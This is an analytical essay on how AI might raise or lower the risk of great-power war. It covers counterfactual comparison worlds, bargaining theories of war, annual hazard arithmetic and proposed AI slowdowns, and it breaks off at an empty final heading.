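# AI's effect on the risk of great-power war: the comparison world and the sign of the estimate

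## What does it mean to say that AI changes the risk of great-power war?

Great-power war is direct armed conflict between two or more of the most powerful states. Such wars are rare, but the Second World War killed some 66 million people. Since 1945 the strongest states have armed against and threatened one another but have not fought another war like it. Historians and political scientists explain this gap in different ways (nuclear weapons, trade, the spread of democracy, luck) and disagree about whether it will last. AI matters to this debate because it could change several things that affect whether states go to war, including the balance of military and economic power, what governments know about their rivals, and how much time leaders have to decide.

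Saying that AI changes the risk of great-power war means comparing the actual world with a hypothetical one, called the comparison world or counterfactual, in which AI is absent, frozen at some level or slower to develop. AI's effect is the difference in risk between the two worlds, and it can depend on which hypothetical world is chosen. A high risk of war is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI raises the risk, because the risk might have been even higher without AI.

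### How likely is a great-power war?

*Great power war*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about 30%. The forecast counts any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. A border war between China and India that ended within a month could qualify. Clare considers a third world war much less likely.

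No authority settles where the threshold should lie. In *Has World War III Already Begun?*, Muggah (2026) points out that neither international law nor conflict research has an agreed definition of world war. He distinguishes several simultaneous confrontations from a single systemic war, and concludes that the latter has not begun. The word "direct" also excludes a great deal, including dangerous involvement in a rival's war that stops short of fighting the rival. In *World War III Alarm Bells Ring on Trump's Watch*, for example, Palmer (2026) quotes the political scientist Paul Poast as saying that Russia, which is fighting in Ukraine, and the United States, which is fighting in Iran, "do everything but pull the triggers in each other's war."

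On Metaculus, a platform that pools many people's predictions, about 3,300 forecasters put the chance at 22% for the question *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, though at another time Metaculus showed 25%. By the criteria that 80,000 Hours lists, that war must kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of world output or over half of world population. This death threshold is about ten thousand times higher than Clare's, yet the forecast is only a little lower than Clare's. The difference in definitions cannot explain why the two estimates are so close, because anyone who gives 22% to a war on such a scale should give a good deal more than 30% to a war with 1,000 battle deaths. The crowd is therefore more pessimistic than Clare.

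The effect of the threshold is clearer for a single pair of states. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic* (2021) gave a 49% chance that fighting between the United States and China would cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. The figure for a US-China war by the same date was 15%. One reader's comment on *War between the US and China*, an essay about such forecasts, suggests that the figures differ because deaths in war follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with many small clashes and a few vast ones, so much of the probability lies in conflicts that stay small.

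The time horizon should matter just as much, though crowds do not always treat it consistently. The crowd forecast for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) had reached 15% by November 2025, the same figure that a much smaller crowd gave for 2050. Both forecasts can be right only if there is almost no risk after 2035. If the risk continued at the same pace, 15% by 2035 would become about 35% by 2050.

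By one definition, a great-power war has already happened. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Barnett, 2020) defined it as a war between any two of the ten largest military spenders. Metaculus resolved this as having occurred in April 2024, probably because wartime budgets had lifted Ukraine into the top ten alongside Russia. A successor question, which defines great powers by economic output, population or a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, has a median forecast date of 2045.

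Survey results can look like these figures, but they measure how many respondents expect a war, not how probable it is. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of 447 experts expect another world war, a multifront conflict among great powers, within ten years. If that 40% all thought such a war 60% likely and everyone else thought it 10% likely, the average forecast would be 30%. *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents in the UN's Global Risk Report of September 2026 expected a large share of humanity to feel the effects of a large-scale war within seven years, but the UN report describes its rankings as measures of perceived risk.

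### From one year to several decades

Forecasts with different end dates can be compared by converting each to an annual hazard, which is the chance that war begins in a given year if it has not begun before. If the hazard is *h* in every year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, where (1 − *h*)ⁿ is the chance that no war begins in those years.

A small annual hazard adds up to a large probability over decades. Over the past 500 years there have been about two great-power wars per century, or 2% a year, and 80,000 Hours calculates that at this rate the chance of at least one over 77 years is about 80%. The same rate gives only a 20% chance of going eighty years without a great-power war, as the world has since 1945. That is some evidence that the hazard has fallen, but not strong evidence, because events with a 20% chance happen often. Allowing for a possible decline,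 Clare estimated a 45% chance of war over the same 77 years, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.8% a year.

The historical rate is based on counts of "general wars", which the political scientist Jack Levy defined as wars that involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 people in battle per million of population. Clare's forecast of 30% before 2050 works out at only about 1.3% a year, even though its threshold is far lower. The forecast therefore departs further from the historical record than a direct comparison of the two rates suggests.

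The hazard may also vary over time. It might be high during a few tense years when one state seems about to pull ahead, and low afterwards. An average over 25 years would hide such a peak, and AI could plausibly create or flatten one.

### Three measures of AI's contribution

Suppose that, for a fixed period and threshold, the risk of war is 5% in the comparison world and 6% in the actual world, which has AI. There are three common ways to express this gap.

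If the actual risk is 6% and the comparison risk is 5%, the risk difference, or marginal contribution, is the actual risk minus the comparison risk, or +1 percentage point. The risk ratio is the actual risk divided by the comparison risk, or 6/5 = 1.2. The attributable share is the risk difference divided by the actual risk, or 1/6 (about 17%). This means that in a large collection of worlds like this one, one in every six wars would, on balance, be due to AI, although we could not tell which one from the share alone.

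If AI lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, the difference is −1 percentage point and the ratio is 0.8. The attributable share is −1/4, which is hard to interpret because a share is not normally negative. It is clearer to say that AI has prevented one fifth of the risk that would have existed without it.

The difference in risk matters most to someone deciding how much effort the problem deserves, because it reflects how many wars AI adds or prevents. The ratio is easier to apply to a different baseline, but it can mislead if reported without one. A ratio of 1.2 adds 0.2 percentage points to a 1% risk and three percentage points to a 15% risk. Both measures also depend on the time horizon. The table assumes a hazard of 1% a year in the comparison world and shows cases where AI raises or lowers it by a fifth.

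| Period | Comparison world (1.0% a year) | AI raises the hazard (1.2% a year) | AI lowers the hazard (0.8% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 11.4% | 7.7% |
| 25 years | 22.2% | 26.1% | 18.2% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 70.1% | 55.2% |

Where AI raises the hazard, the difference grows from 0.2 percentage points over one year to almost 4 over 25 years and nearly 7 over a century. The ratio falls from 1.2 over one year to about 1.1 over a century, because war becomes likely in every world over a long enough period. Two analysts who agree on AI's annual effect could therefore publish ratios that seem to conflict if they use different periods.

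A forecast of the risk of war in the actual world does not show whether AI raises or lowers that risk. If a forecast of 30% before 2050 is correct and the ratio of the actual risk to the risk in the comparison world is 1.2, the comparison world has a risk of 25% and AI has added 5 percentage points. If the ratio is 0.8, the comparison world has a risk of 37.5% and AI has removed 7.5 points. It is also unclear whether such forecasts already include AI. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. In the survey that Aylward and colleagues describe, 56% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next decade and 32% expected a negative one. Global affairs cover much more than war, but two in five of the same experts foresee a world war.

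### Why states fight, and where AI comes in

Estimating whether AI raises or lowers the risk of great-power war requires a theory of what causes war, because AI would change the risk by acting on those causes. Most current theories start from a puzzle that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) put at the centre of the subject, the question of why wars recur even though they are costly and both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces.

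In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of war to A and B are *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ as fractions of the stake, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. This bargaining range exists as long as the two sides can divide the stake and neither is risk-seeking. Expecting to gain from war therefore does not explain why a state fights, because a bargain could have delivered the gain at lower cost.

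Private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not, can eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If both sides are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argues that ignorance alone is not enough to explain war, since states can talk. But a state has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so its rival has reason to disbelieve even an honest statement. AI that reads satellite images well could show each side what forces the other has, while secret AI capabilities, which cannot be shown in a military parade, would give both sides more to bluff about.

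A commitment problem arises when a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. The main example is preventive war, which a state starts now to stop a rival from becoming stronger. If the two states in the $100 example have even odds today, but one expects a 90% chance of winning next year, its declining rival can fight now for an expected $30. Next year war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10 to that rival, which would then have to accept almost any terms. The rising state would willingly promise a permanent fair share, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong. Fearon stresses that the missing guarantee causes the war, not the shift in power alone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both mechanisms to AI and gives more weight to the commitment problem, as a source of pre-emptive war. A race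 for a decisive lead in AI would worsen the problem, while AI that made cheating on an agreement easier to detect would ease it.

Fearon's remaining explanation for war is that some stakes cannot be divided, such as which prince takes a throne. He found this less convincing because states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues, or even draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Lasting supremacy in AI might seem indivisible, but the wealth from AI would also make it easier to compensate the loser.

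All this assumes that leaders reason well and are held accountable for a war's losses, but many do not reason well and are not held accountable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, James Lindsay draws on the historian Odd Arne Westad to describe leaders in 1914 who were comfortable threatening war and failed to see where their threats led. Some also began to think that if war was unavoidable, it was better to fight it now, so the same crisis involved both misjudgement and the preventive motive. AI advisers might catch such errors, or they might speed up events until nobody has time to catch them.

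Leaders may also enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon leaves such cases out of the model but considers them very important in practice. Machines that fight in place of soldiers would further reduce the political risk of war for a leader who fears only the public's anger at casualties, while legislators and journalists could use AI tools to make a false case for war harder to sustain.

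## Which world should the actual one be compared with?

People who argue about whether AI strengthens or weakens these causes of war seldom say which comparison world they mean, and there are at least six candidates.

| Comparison world | What the difference in risk measures |
|---|---|
| No modern AI since a stated date | AI's historical responsibility for today's risk |
| Capabilities frozen at today's level | The effect of further progress |
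| Slower AI everywhere | The effect of an agreed slowdown |
| Slower AI in one country | The effect of unilateral restraint |
| The same AI without a race | The effect of rivalry |
| AI without military use | The effect of arms control |

A policy that brings about one of these worlds would change the risk in the opposite direction to AI's marginal contribution. If the actual world is two percentage points riskier than a world with an agreed slowdown, the slowdown would lower the risk by two points.

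None of these worlds is fully specified by its label. A world with no modern AI needs a starting date. If its history departs from ours in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, it has neither today's chatbots nor the software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. If the split comes in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, it still has the drone software. Freezing capabilities today would not stop armies from adopting the systems that already exist, which could take them a decade, so a forecaster has to say whether adoption continues. (Whether such worlds hold together at all is a separate problem.)

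Slowing AI worldwide would almost certainly require an agreement between the United States and China. Rivals able to reach such an agreement might be less likely to fight regardless of how AI developed. Someone deciding whether to sign should count any trust that signing would create, but someone estimating AI's own effect on the risk of war should exclude it.

If AI progress is slower in only one country in the comparison world, the effect on the risk of war depends largely on which country it is. If the leader slows down, its rival catches up and has less reason to fear being overpowered, though the leader may begin to fear being overtaken. If the follower slows down, the gap widens and the follower has a stronger motive for preventive war.

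The world with the same AI and no race matters most to those who think rivalry is the real danger. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They trace the race to a belief that the first state to develop AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare counters to rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. It draws on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The relevant comparison is therefore a world with the same technology but less fear of losing the race.

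But racing is part of the reason the technology arrives when it does, and companies are racing as well as governments. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how a contest between AI labs became a contest between the largest companies on Earth in 2023. Those companies might keep competing just as hard if governments stopped racing.

Even in a world where AI had no military use, it would affect economic growth, so one state could still pull ahead and spend its new wealth on ordinary weapons. This comparison also has to define which uses count as military. The same image-reading software can be used to choose a target or to check that a rival has dismantled its missiles, so a ban on all intelligence work would remove some of AI's benefits along with its dangers.

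### How the sign can flip

Suppose the risk of great-power war over the next ten years is 6% in the actual world. This figure and those below are invented to show the arithmetic. Without modern AI, the risk would be 5%. With AI in civilian use only, it would be 7%, because governments would lose the better early warning that military AI gives them. The risk would be 4% if AI developed more slowly everywhere, and 8% if it developed more slowly in one country.

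AI then raises the risk by 1 percentage point compared with the world without modern AI and by 2 points compared with the agreed slowdown. It lowers the risk by 1 point compared with the world without military AI and by 2 points compared with the unilateral slowdown. The sign changes only because the comparison world does, since the actual world is the same in all four cases.

All four answers can be true at once. In this example, civilian AI raises the risk from 5% to 7%, and military AI lowers it to 6%. An analyst who reports +1 and another who reports −1 may therefore agree about the risk in every one of these worlds. They will seem to disagree if one writes that AI makes war more likely, the other writes that it makes war less likely, and neither states the comparison.

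Evidence that an agreed slowdown would reduce risk does not support slowing down alone, which in this example would add two points of risk instead of removing two.

### No AI, or the least AI that is achievable

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which is about risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, contains a definition that narrows the choice of comparison world. According to the encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor*, a risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe and a security factor lowers it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes great-power war as a commonly cited risk factor and considers whether present-day AI is another.

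Ord measures a factor's contribution as the risk at the factor's present level minus the risk at its minimum achievable level. In his main example the factor is great-power war and the outcome is existential catastrophe. The same definition works one step earlier in the chain, with AI as the factor and great-power war as the outcome:

AI's contribution = P(war, with AI on its present path) − P(war, with AI at its minimum achievable level)

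"Present path" replaces "present level" here because AI's capabilities will not stand still over the period of the forecast.

The lowest achievable level of AI is well above zero, since the methods are public, the chips exist and many people have copies of capable models. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. If they were right, a world that never gets superintelligence was barely achievable, and we would learn little from comparing the actual world with it about what any government could gain by trying to stop superintelligence. But what is achievable depends partly on politics, and can change within a few years.

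In the example, the risk is 6% with AI on its present path and 5% with no modern AI. If the strictest feasible controls would lower it to 5.8%, AI contributes one percentage point compared with no modern AI, but only 0.2 points by Ord's definition. The one-point figure fairly describes AI's historical role, but it overstates by a factor of five how much a campaign against AI could reduce the risk.

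Even the sign of the estimate can depend on how far AI could be reduced. Ord notes that some variables increase risk over one part of their range and reduce it over another, and suggests treating these as a more complicated kind of factor. AI may well be one of them, since moderately capable AI might unsettle the military balance before better AI made agreements easier to verify. If the risk were 5% with no AI, 6.5% at the lowest achievable level of AI and 6% on the present path, AI's contribution would be +1 percentage point compared with no AI and −0.5 points compared with the achievable minimum. Cutting AI as far as possible would then make war more likely, even though a world that had never had AI would have been safer.

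Ord uses a simpler comparison in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He imagines pressing a button that guarantees there will be no great-power war over the next century. He thinks this would remove about a tenth of the existential risk, which he puts at one in six, so great-power war contributes one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. This comparison is easier to think about, but it eliminates great-power war whether or not that is achievable, so the answer is an upper limit on how much peacemakers could reduce existential risk by preventing such wars.

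The book words the question slightly differently. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of discussion notes, quotes Ord asking how much risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Knowing that the coming century will have no great-power war would also be evidence of competent leaders and working institutions, which reduce other dangers too. Pressing the button would bring about only peace and its consequences, so the two questions can have different answers.

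Ord makes the same distinction when he looks back at climate change. Efforts to cut emissions have made the risk lower than it would have been. Better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide have also lowered the estimated risk, but by showing that the worst cases had always been less likely than people feared. An estimate of AI's effect on war can be wrong if it misses this distinction. If AI progress turns out to be slow and the 2030s peaceful, slow progress may have helped to keep the peace, or the great powers may have been on good terms and felt no need to rush.

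Contributions also overlap. 80,000 Hours quotes Ord's explanation that the shares of different factors need not add up to the whole, because eliminating one factor can remove part of another's contribution. In a separate example, the risk is again 6%, but two of the six points come from a race to build military AI, and military AI has no other effect. Either ending the race or banning military AI would reduce the risk to 4%. Doing both would still leave it at 4%, although adding the two effects together would give 2%.

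### Business as usual and best guesses

The actual world needs a description too, because its next ten years haven't happened yet. One option is to assume that governments and companies will do no more about the danger than they do today. The other is to make a best guess that includes how they will probably respond.

Ord's one in six is a best guess. *The Precipice* puts the risk under business as usual at one in three, like Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and Ord expects humanity to remove one of them in time. He considered a business-as-usual figure misleading because it would overstate the chance of catastrophe. But such a figure is useful for showing how much the response achieves.

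Mixing business-as-usual and best-guess forecasts can reverse the sign of AI's estimated effect on the risk of war. Suppose the ten-year risk is 8% if governments ignore the dangers of AI, and 6% on the best guess that they will set up some hotlines and limits. Compared with a world where the risk is 7%, AI raises the risk by one percentage point under business as usual and lowers it by one on the best guess. Both answers are legitimate, but the 6% includes the effect of diplomacy as well as AI. A best guess about the comparison world should also account for how governments would respond there, since they might be less alarmed and prepare less if AI were slower.

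A best guess creates a further difficulty for anyone whose own decision is one of the things being guessed. Suppose that the risk is 5% with an agreed slowdown and 7% without one, and that a slowdown has an even chance of happening. The best guess is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 7% = 6%. Comparing this with the 5% suggests that the slowdown lowers the risk by one percentage point, when it actually lowers it by two, because the best guess already includes half of the benefit. To judge the slowdown, a government has to compare the world with it to the world without it.

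### What "slower AI" could mean

A delay is easy to confuse with a lasting reduction in speed. Suppose that in one world AI stands still for two years and then resumes its old pace, while in another it advances at half speed from the start. After four years, both worlds have made two years' worth of normal progress, so a forecaster told only that AI is "two years behind" cannot tell them apart. After ten years, the world that paused has made eight years' worth and the half-speed world only five.

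Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written about how rapid AI progress could lead to nuclear or other all-out war, thinks the difference matters a great deal. He attributes much of the danger to the speed of change. Leaders may misread a strategic position that is new every year. Rivals keep their promises partly because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish cheating, but a state that pulls far ahead might escape punishment. States also have more secrets worth keeping when technology changes quickly. Cotton-Barratt concludes that a persistent slowdown would help, though he finds it hard to identify actions that would produce one.

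He is warier of a temporary pause, because it might make the following period more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret. Chips would also keep accumulating during the pause, a problem known as hardware overhang, so progress could jump once it ended. But he thinks a well-timed pause could help if leaders used it to reach a common understanding of the situation.

A toy calculation shows what this argument depends on. Assume that AI progress at normal speed adds 1% a year to the hazard of war, and that this addition grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. The table shows three routes to a capability that takes four years to reach at normal speed. The totals are slightly too high because they are simple sums of the annual figures.

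| Route | Years taken | Added hazard | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 4 | 1% a year | 4 points |
| Half speed throughout | 8 | 0.25% a year | 2 points |
| Two-year pause, then double speed | 4 | None for 2 years, then 4% a year | 8 points |

On these assumptions Cotton-Barratt is right on both counts, since a steadily slow transition halves the danger and a pause followed by a rush doubles it. But if the added hazard is proportional to speed, every route adds four points, because halving the speed halves the danger each year and doubles the number of years. If the hazard falls less than proportionally as the transition slows, the slow route is the most dangerous of the three. That could happen if the danger comes mainly from one state being ahead of another, since a slower transition might keep the gap open for longer. Cotton-Barratt does not estimate how the hazard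 varies with speed, so the case for a slowdown is plausible but incomplete.

The table compares worlds at equal capability. Most forecasts compare them at equal calendar dates, which can give a different answer. If the most dangerous years are 2034 and 2035, a four-year delay moves them to 2038 and 2039. A forecast that ends in 2036 will show a large fall in risk, although the delay may only have postponed the risk. The delay helps in the long run if people use the extra years well.

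Comparing worlds at equal capability biases the estimate in the other direction. If reaching some level of AI takes twenty years instead of ten, the slower world is exposed to every ordinary cause of war for ten more years. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of war before that level is reached rises from 9.6% to 18.2%, even if AI itself adds nothing. But the same calendar years also pass in the faster world, with more advanced AI. Whether the delay actually increases the risk of war therefore depends on whether advanced AI would make those years safer.

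An interview with Ord in the Los Angeles Review of Books discusses his book's distinction between state risks, which last as long as some condition does and call for speed, and transition risks, which come from passing through a change and call for care. The nuclear standoff between great powers is a state risk, and a sudden shift of power caused by AI would be a transition risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a similar division, with "step risks" in place of transition risks, and treats war and hardware overhang as further considerations. Slower AI may make the transition gentler, but it prolongs the standoff if advanced AI would have ended it. The comparison should count both effects, over a period long enough for the slower world to complete the transition.

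### The proposals of late 2026

A world with slower AI, until recently mostly a thought experiment, became a policy choice on 30 November 2026, when the heads of two leading AI companies called for limits.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far their systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and people's abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. In 2023 they had emphasised how difficult and risky it would be to stop. The two positions are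 compatible, since a company can refuse to build something it thinks others will build anyway, but Altman and Brockman now treat not building superintelligence as an option.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic is delaying the start of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

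These measures correspond to different comparison worlds. The six-week postponement is a one-off delay, while the 14-day wait recurs with every generation of models, so it is more like a slowdown. After three generations the waits add up to 42 days, the same as the postponement. If Anthropic produced a new generation every six months, the waits would add up to 140 days after five years, though the actual delay would probably be shorter because other research can continue during each wait. Both measures are restraints imposed by one company on itself, and if its competitors do not follow, the effect on the balance between states may be close to zero.

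OpenAI's proposal is harder to classify. A ceiling that rises in steps could produce either a steady slowdown or a series of pauses, each followed by a burst of progress that labs had held back. Cotton-Barratt's argument favours the steady version. The outcome would depend largely on how large the steps were and whether labs could prepare the next one in advance.

Who takes part matters even more. Altman and Brockman describe their commitment as one that "every frontier lab should be willing to make". If American and Chinese labs both adopted it, the comparison would be between agreed restraint and no agreement, but if only American labs did, it would be between unilateral restraint and none. In the example above, agreed and unilateral slowdowns had opposite effects on the risk of war. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman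 and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed. Such a body would come closer to slowing AI everywhere, provided the most powerful states accepted its authority.

The main stated purpose of the limits is to keep people in control of AI. As a side effect, they could raise or lower the risk of war. A government weighing the limits should consider this effect, because a measure that makes AI easier to control could still leave one great power more afraid of another.

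### Matching the comparison to the decision

The right comparison depends on the decision being made. Decision-makers should describe what would happen under each option, including how other states would respond, and compare those worlds over the same period and with the same definition of war.

A government invited to join an international slowdown should compare joining with refusing. If it expects some members to cheat, it should include that cheating in the world where it joins. It cannot choose a world without AI, or one in which every state slows down willingly. A defence ministry considering AI for its early-warning radars should make a narrower comparison, between the same armed forces with and without the new system. It learns little from an estimate for all military AI, because most of that AI will exist whatever the ministry decides.

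A historian assigning responsibility can compare the present with a world in which modern AI never appeared, because that world doesn't have to be one anyone could bring about. A city deciding how many shelters to build doesn't need a comparison world. If the risk of war is 6%, the city should plan for that risk whether AI has raised or lowered it.

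## Can a world without AI be described consistently?

A world without AI would also lack much that exists only because of AI, and some of that affects the risk of war. The US government would have less reason to keep advanced chips out of China. Taiwan's chip plants would be worth less, and the money now going into data centres would go elsewhere. Anyone comparing the two worlds needs a rule for which of these differences to count.

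Political scientists face the same problem when they explain a single war, because they cannot rerun history with one thing changed. According to Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, researchers who cannot experiment have only two ways to check whether one event caused another. They can compare actual cases with and without the suspected cause, or they can imagine the case in question without it and argue about what would have happened. Such an argument can be no stronger than the independently supported general principles and historical facts it relies on.

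### Tests for an imagined past

Fearon's clearest example is the First World War. In 1914 many European leaders believed that striking first would bring enormous advantages, and the political scientist Stephen Van Evera considered this belief a major cause of the war. He argued that if leaders had understood how strong the defence was, they would have mobilised more slowly and had more time to correct mistakes, and Austria's quarrel with Serbia would probably have stayed minor. Scott Sagan objected that leaders with purely defensive armies could not have made credible threats on behalf of their allies, and that smaller wars might have followed in which Germany lost Austria or Russia lost France. Van Evera had changed one belief and left the rest of Europe as it was, although the alliances depended partly on that belief.

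The property Sagan found missing is what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called "cotenability". An imagined change is cotenable with the facts in an argument if those facts could still have held had the change occurred. To test for this, Fearon says, the analyst must ask whether changing one factor means changing others that would also have affected the outcome.

Whether the factor was bound to occur is a separate matter because, as Fearon argues, an inevitable event can still have effects. He was replying to Jon Elster's criticism of the economic historian Robert Fogel, who imagined nineteenth-century America without railroads and concluded that its economy would have grown only slightly more slowly. Elster thought it nonsensical to ask whether the internal combustion engine would have come sooner in that world, because a theory good enough to answer would also show that railroads had to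 come when they did. Even if cheap chips and abundant data made AI inevitable, that is no objection to imagining a world without it. A critic has to show that whatever kept AI away would also have made war more or less likely.

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin included cotenability among six criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Under another of these, the minimal-rewrite rule, the analyst changes as few well-established historical facts as possible, which rules out giving Napoleon missiles. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, doubts that the rule is universal, since a factor can matter greatly even if its absence is far-fetched. But Virmajoki accepts it as practical advice, because there may be nothing in actual history to compare with a wildly different past. Fearon likewise expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to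 pass the cotenability test more easily than big ones such as nationalism.

Because AI has affected so much, the minimal-rewrite rule favours a comparison world that splits from ours late. A world that stops developing AI in 2022 needs much less rewriting than one without neural networks after 2012, but it keeps ten years of AI, so comparing it with ours measures only the effect of AI development since 2022.

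### Why the AI is missing

Virmajoki uses breakfast to explain a further difficulty. Whether Virmajoki would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen depends on why there was none. If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten the oatmeal, the bread would still have been there.

The absence of AI is ambiguous in the same way. If chips had stopped improving in 2012, AI would have stalled, but so would phones and cheap drones. If governments had banned neural networks and enforced the ban worldwide, they would have needed a degree of trust in one another, or of control over their citizens, that could affect the risk of war more than AI does. If researchers had failed to find methods that work, little else would have been different, but it is hard to believe that all of them would have failed for so long.

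The scenario in which AI research fails is the best comparison for measuring AI's own effect, though it is implausible. Virmajoki argues that to find what the oatmeal changed, we should remove it in a way that changes nothing else, even if that isn't the most likely way to lose it. The effects of the strange removal itself should not count. A person whose oatmeal vanished overnight might become paranoid, but avoiding that paranoia is not a benefit of oatmeal. Similarly, the world without AI should not include a decade in which scientists are baffled that large neural networks learn nothing.

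A workable rule is to include in the estimate any changes that happen because AI is absent, since AI affects the risk of war through them. Conditions that would have had to change first for AI to be absent should be held at their actual values. If an analyst removes AI by imagining a world government, for example, the estimate will include effects of that government that have nothing to do with AI. Forgetting Sagan's point causes the opposite error, because it leaves out real consequences of AI.

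| Feature of the world | What to do with it in the world without AI |
|---|---|
| Export controls meant to slow China's AI | Let them disappear |
| Spending on data centres | Let it move to other uses |
| Demand for advanced chips after the split | Let it fall |
| Chip technology up to the split | Keep it |
| China's claim to Taiwan | Keep it |
| Trust or coercion needed to enforce a ban on AI | Do not add it |

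The rule still permits narrower questions. Virmajoki notes that when one thing affects another both directly and through an intermediate factor, an analyst may let that factor change or hold it fixed, but must say which. If the intermediate factor is chip policy, letting it change gives AI's total effect on the risk of war, while holding it fixed gives the effect AI has by other routes.

### Chips, Taiwan and growth

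In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly to slow the development of Chinese military AI. A comparison world that diverges from ours in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, therefore still has these controls. A world that diverges in 2012 lacks most of the reasons for them but still has some friction over chips. The US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer in 2015, citing nuclear weapons research, and in 2020 it cut the telecoms company Huawei off from Taiwan's leading chipmaker. Removing the whole dispute from the comparison world would attribute all of it to AI, although it had other causes too.

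China's claim to Taiwan dates from 1949, long before anyone made chips there, so a world without AI would still contain one of the most likely causes of a war between the United States and China. Taiwan's plants make most of the world's most advanced chips, and AI makes those plants more valuable, which could make war more or less likely. An invasion would probably halt production and hurt China's own industry. That gives China a reason not to invade, but export controls weaken that reason by denying China the best chips anyway. The United States also has more to lose if China takes the island, which might deter an attack but makes the United States more likely to join the fighting if China does attack.

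The chance of a great-power war over Taiwan is the chance of an attack multiplied by the chance that the United States then fights. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 5% with AI and 6% without it, and that the chance of the United States fighting is 60% with AI and 45% without it. The risk of war is then 0.05 × 0.60 = 3.0% with AI and 0.06 × 0.45 = 2.7% without it, so AI raises the risk of war even though it makes an attack less likely. If the chance of the United States fighting without AI were 55% instead, the risk without AI would be 3.3%, and AI would lower it. The sign of AI's effect depends on how much of America's commitment to Taiwan comes from chips for AI rather than from other chips, alliances and prestige.

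AI also shifts the balance of power through growth. Spending on data centres has contributed to recent US growth, but only part of that contribution would have been lost without AI, because investors would have put much of their money into something else. Fogel argued similarly that without railroads, Americans would have moved much of their freight by canal and wagon. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year and AI accounts for one percentage point of this, but other projects would have replaced 70% of AI's contribution. Growth without AI would then be 2.7%, not 2%. After ten years, AI would have made the economy about 3% larger, whereas subtracting its whole contribution would suggest 10%. The balance of power shifts even less if AI also speeds up China's growth.

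The replacement projects could themselves affect the risk of war. Engineers who now train language models might have designed video games or missiles. Elster's objection is strong here, since anyone who could predict which inventions would have come sooner could probably have predicted AI as well. It is safer to assume that the money and talent would have spread across other industries roughly as they did before the boom than to predict inventions. That assumption could be wrong, but it keeps the analyst from choosing whichever technology suits the argument.

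### Fear of AI that does not exist yet

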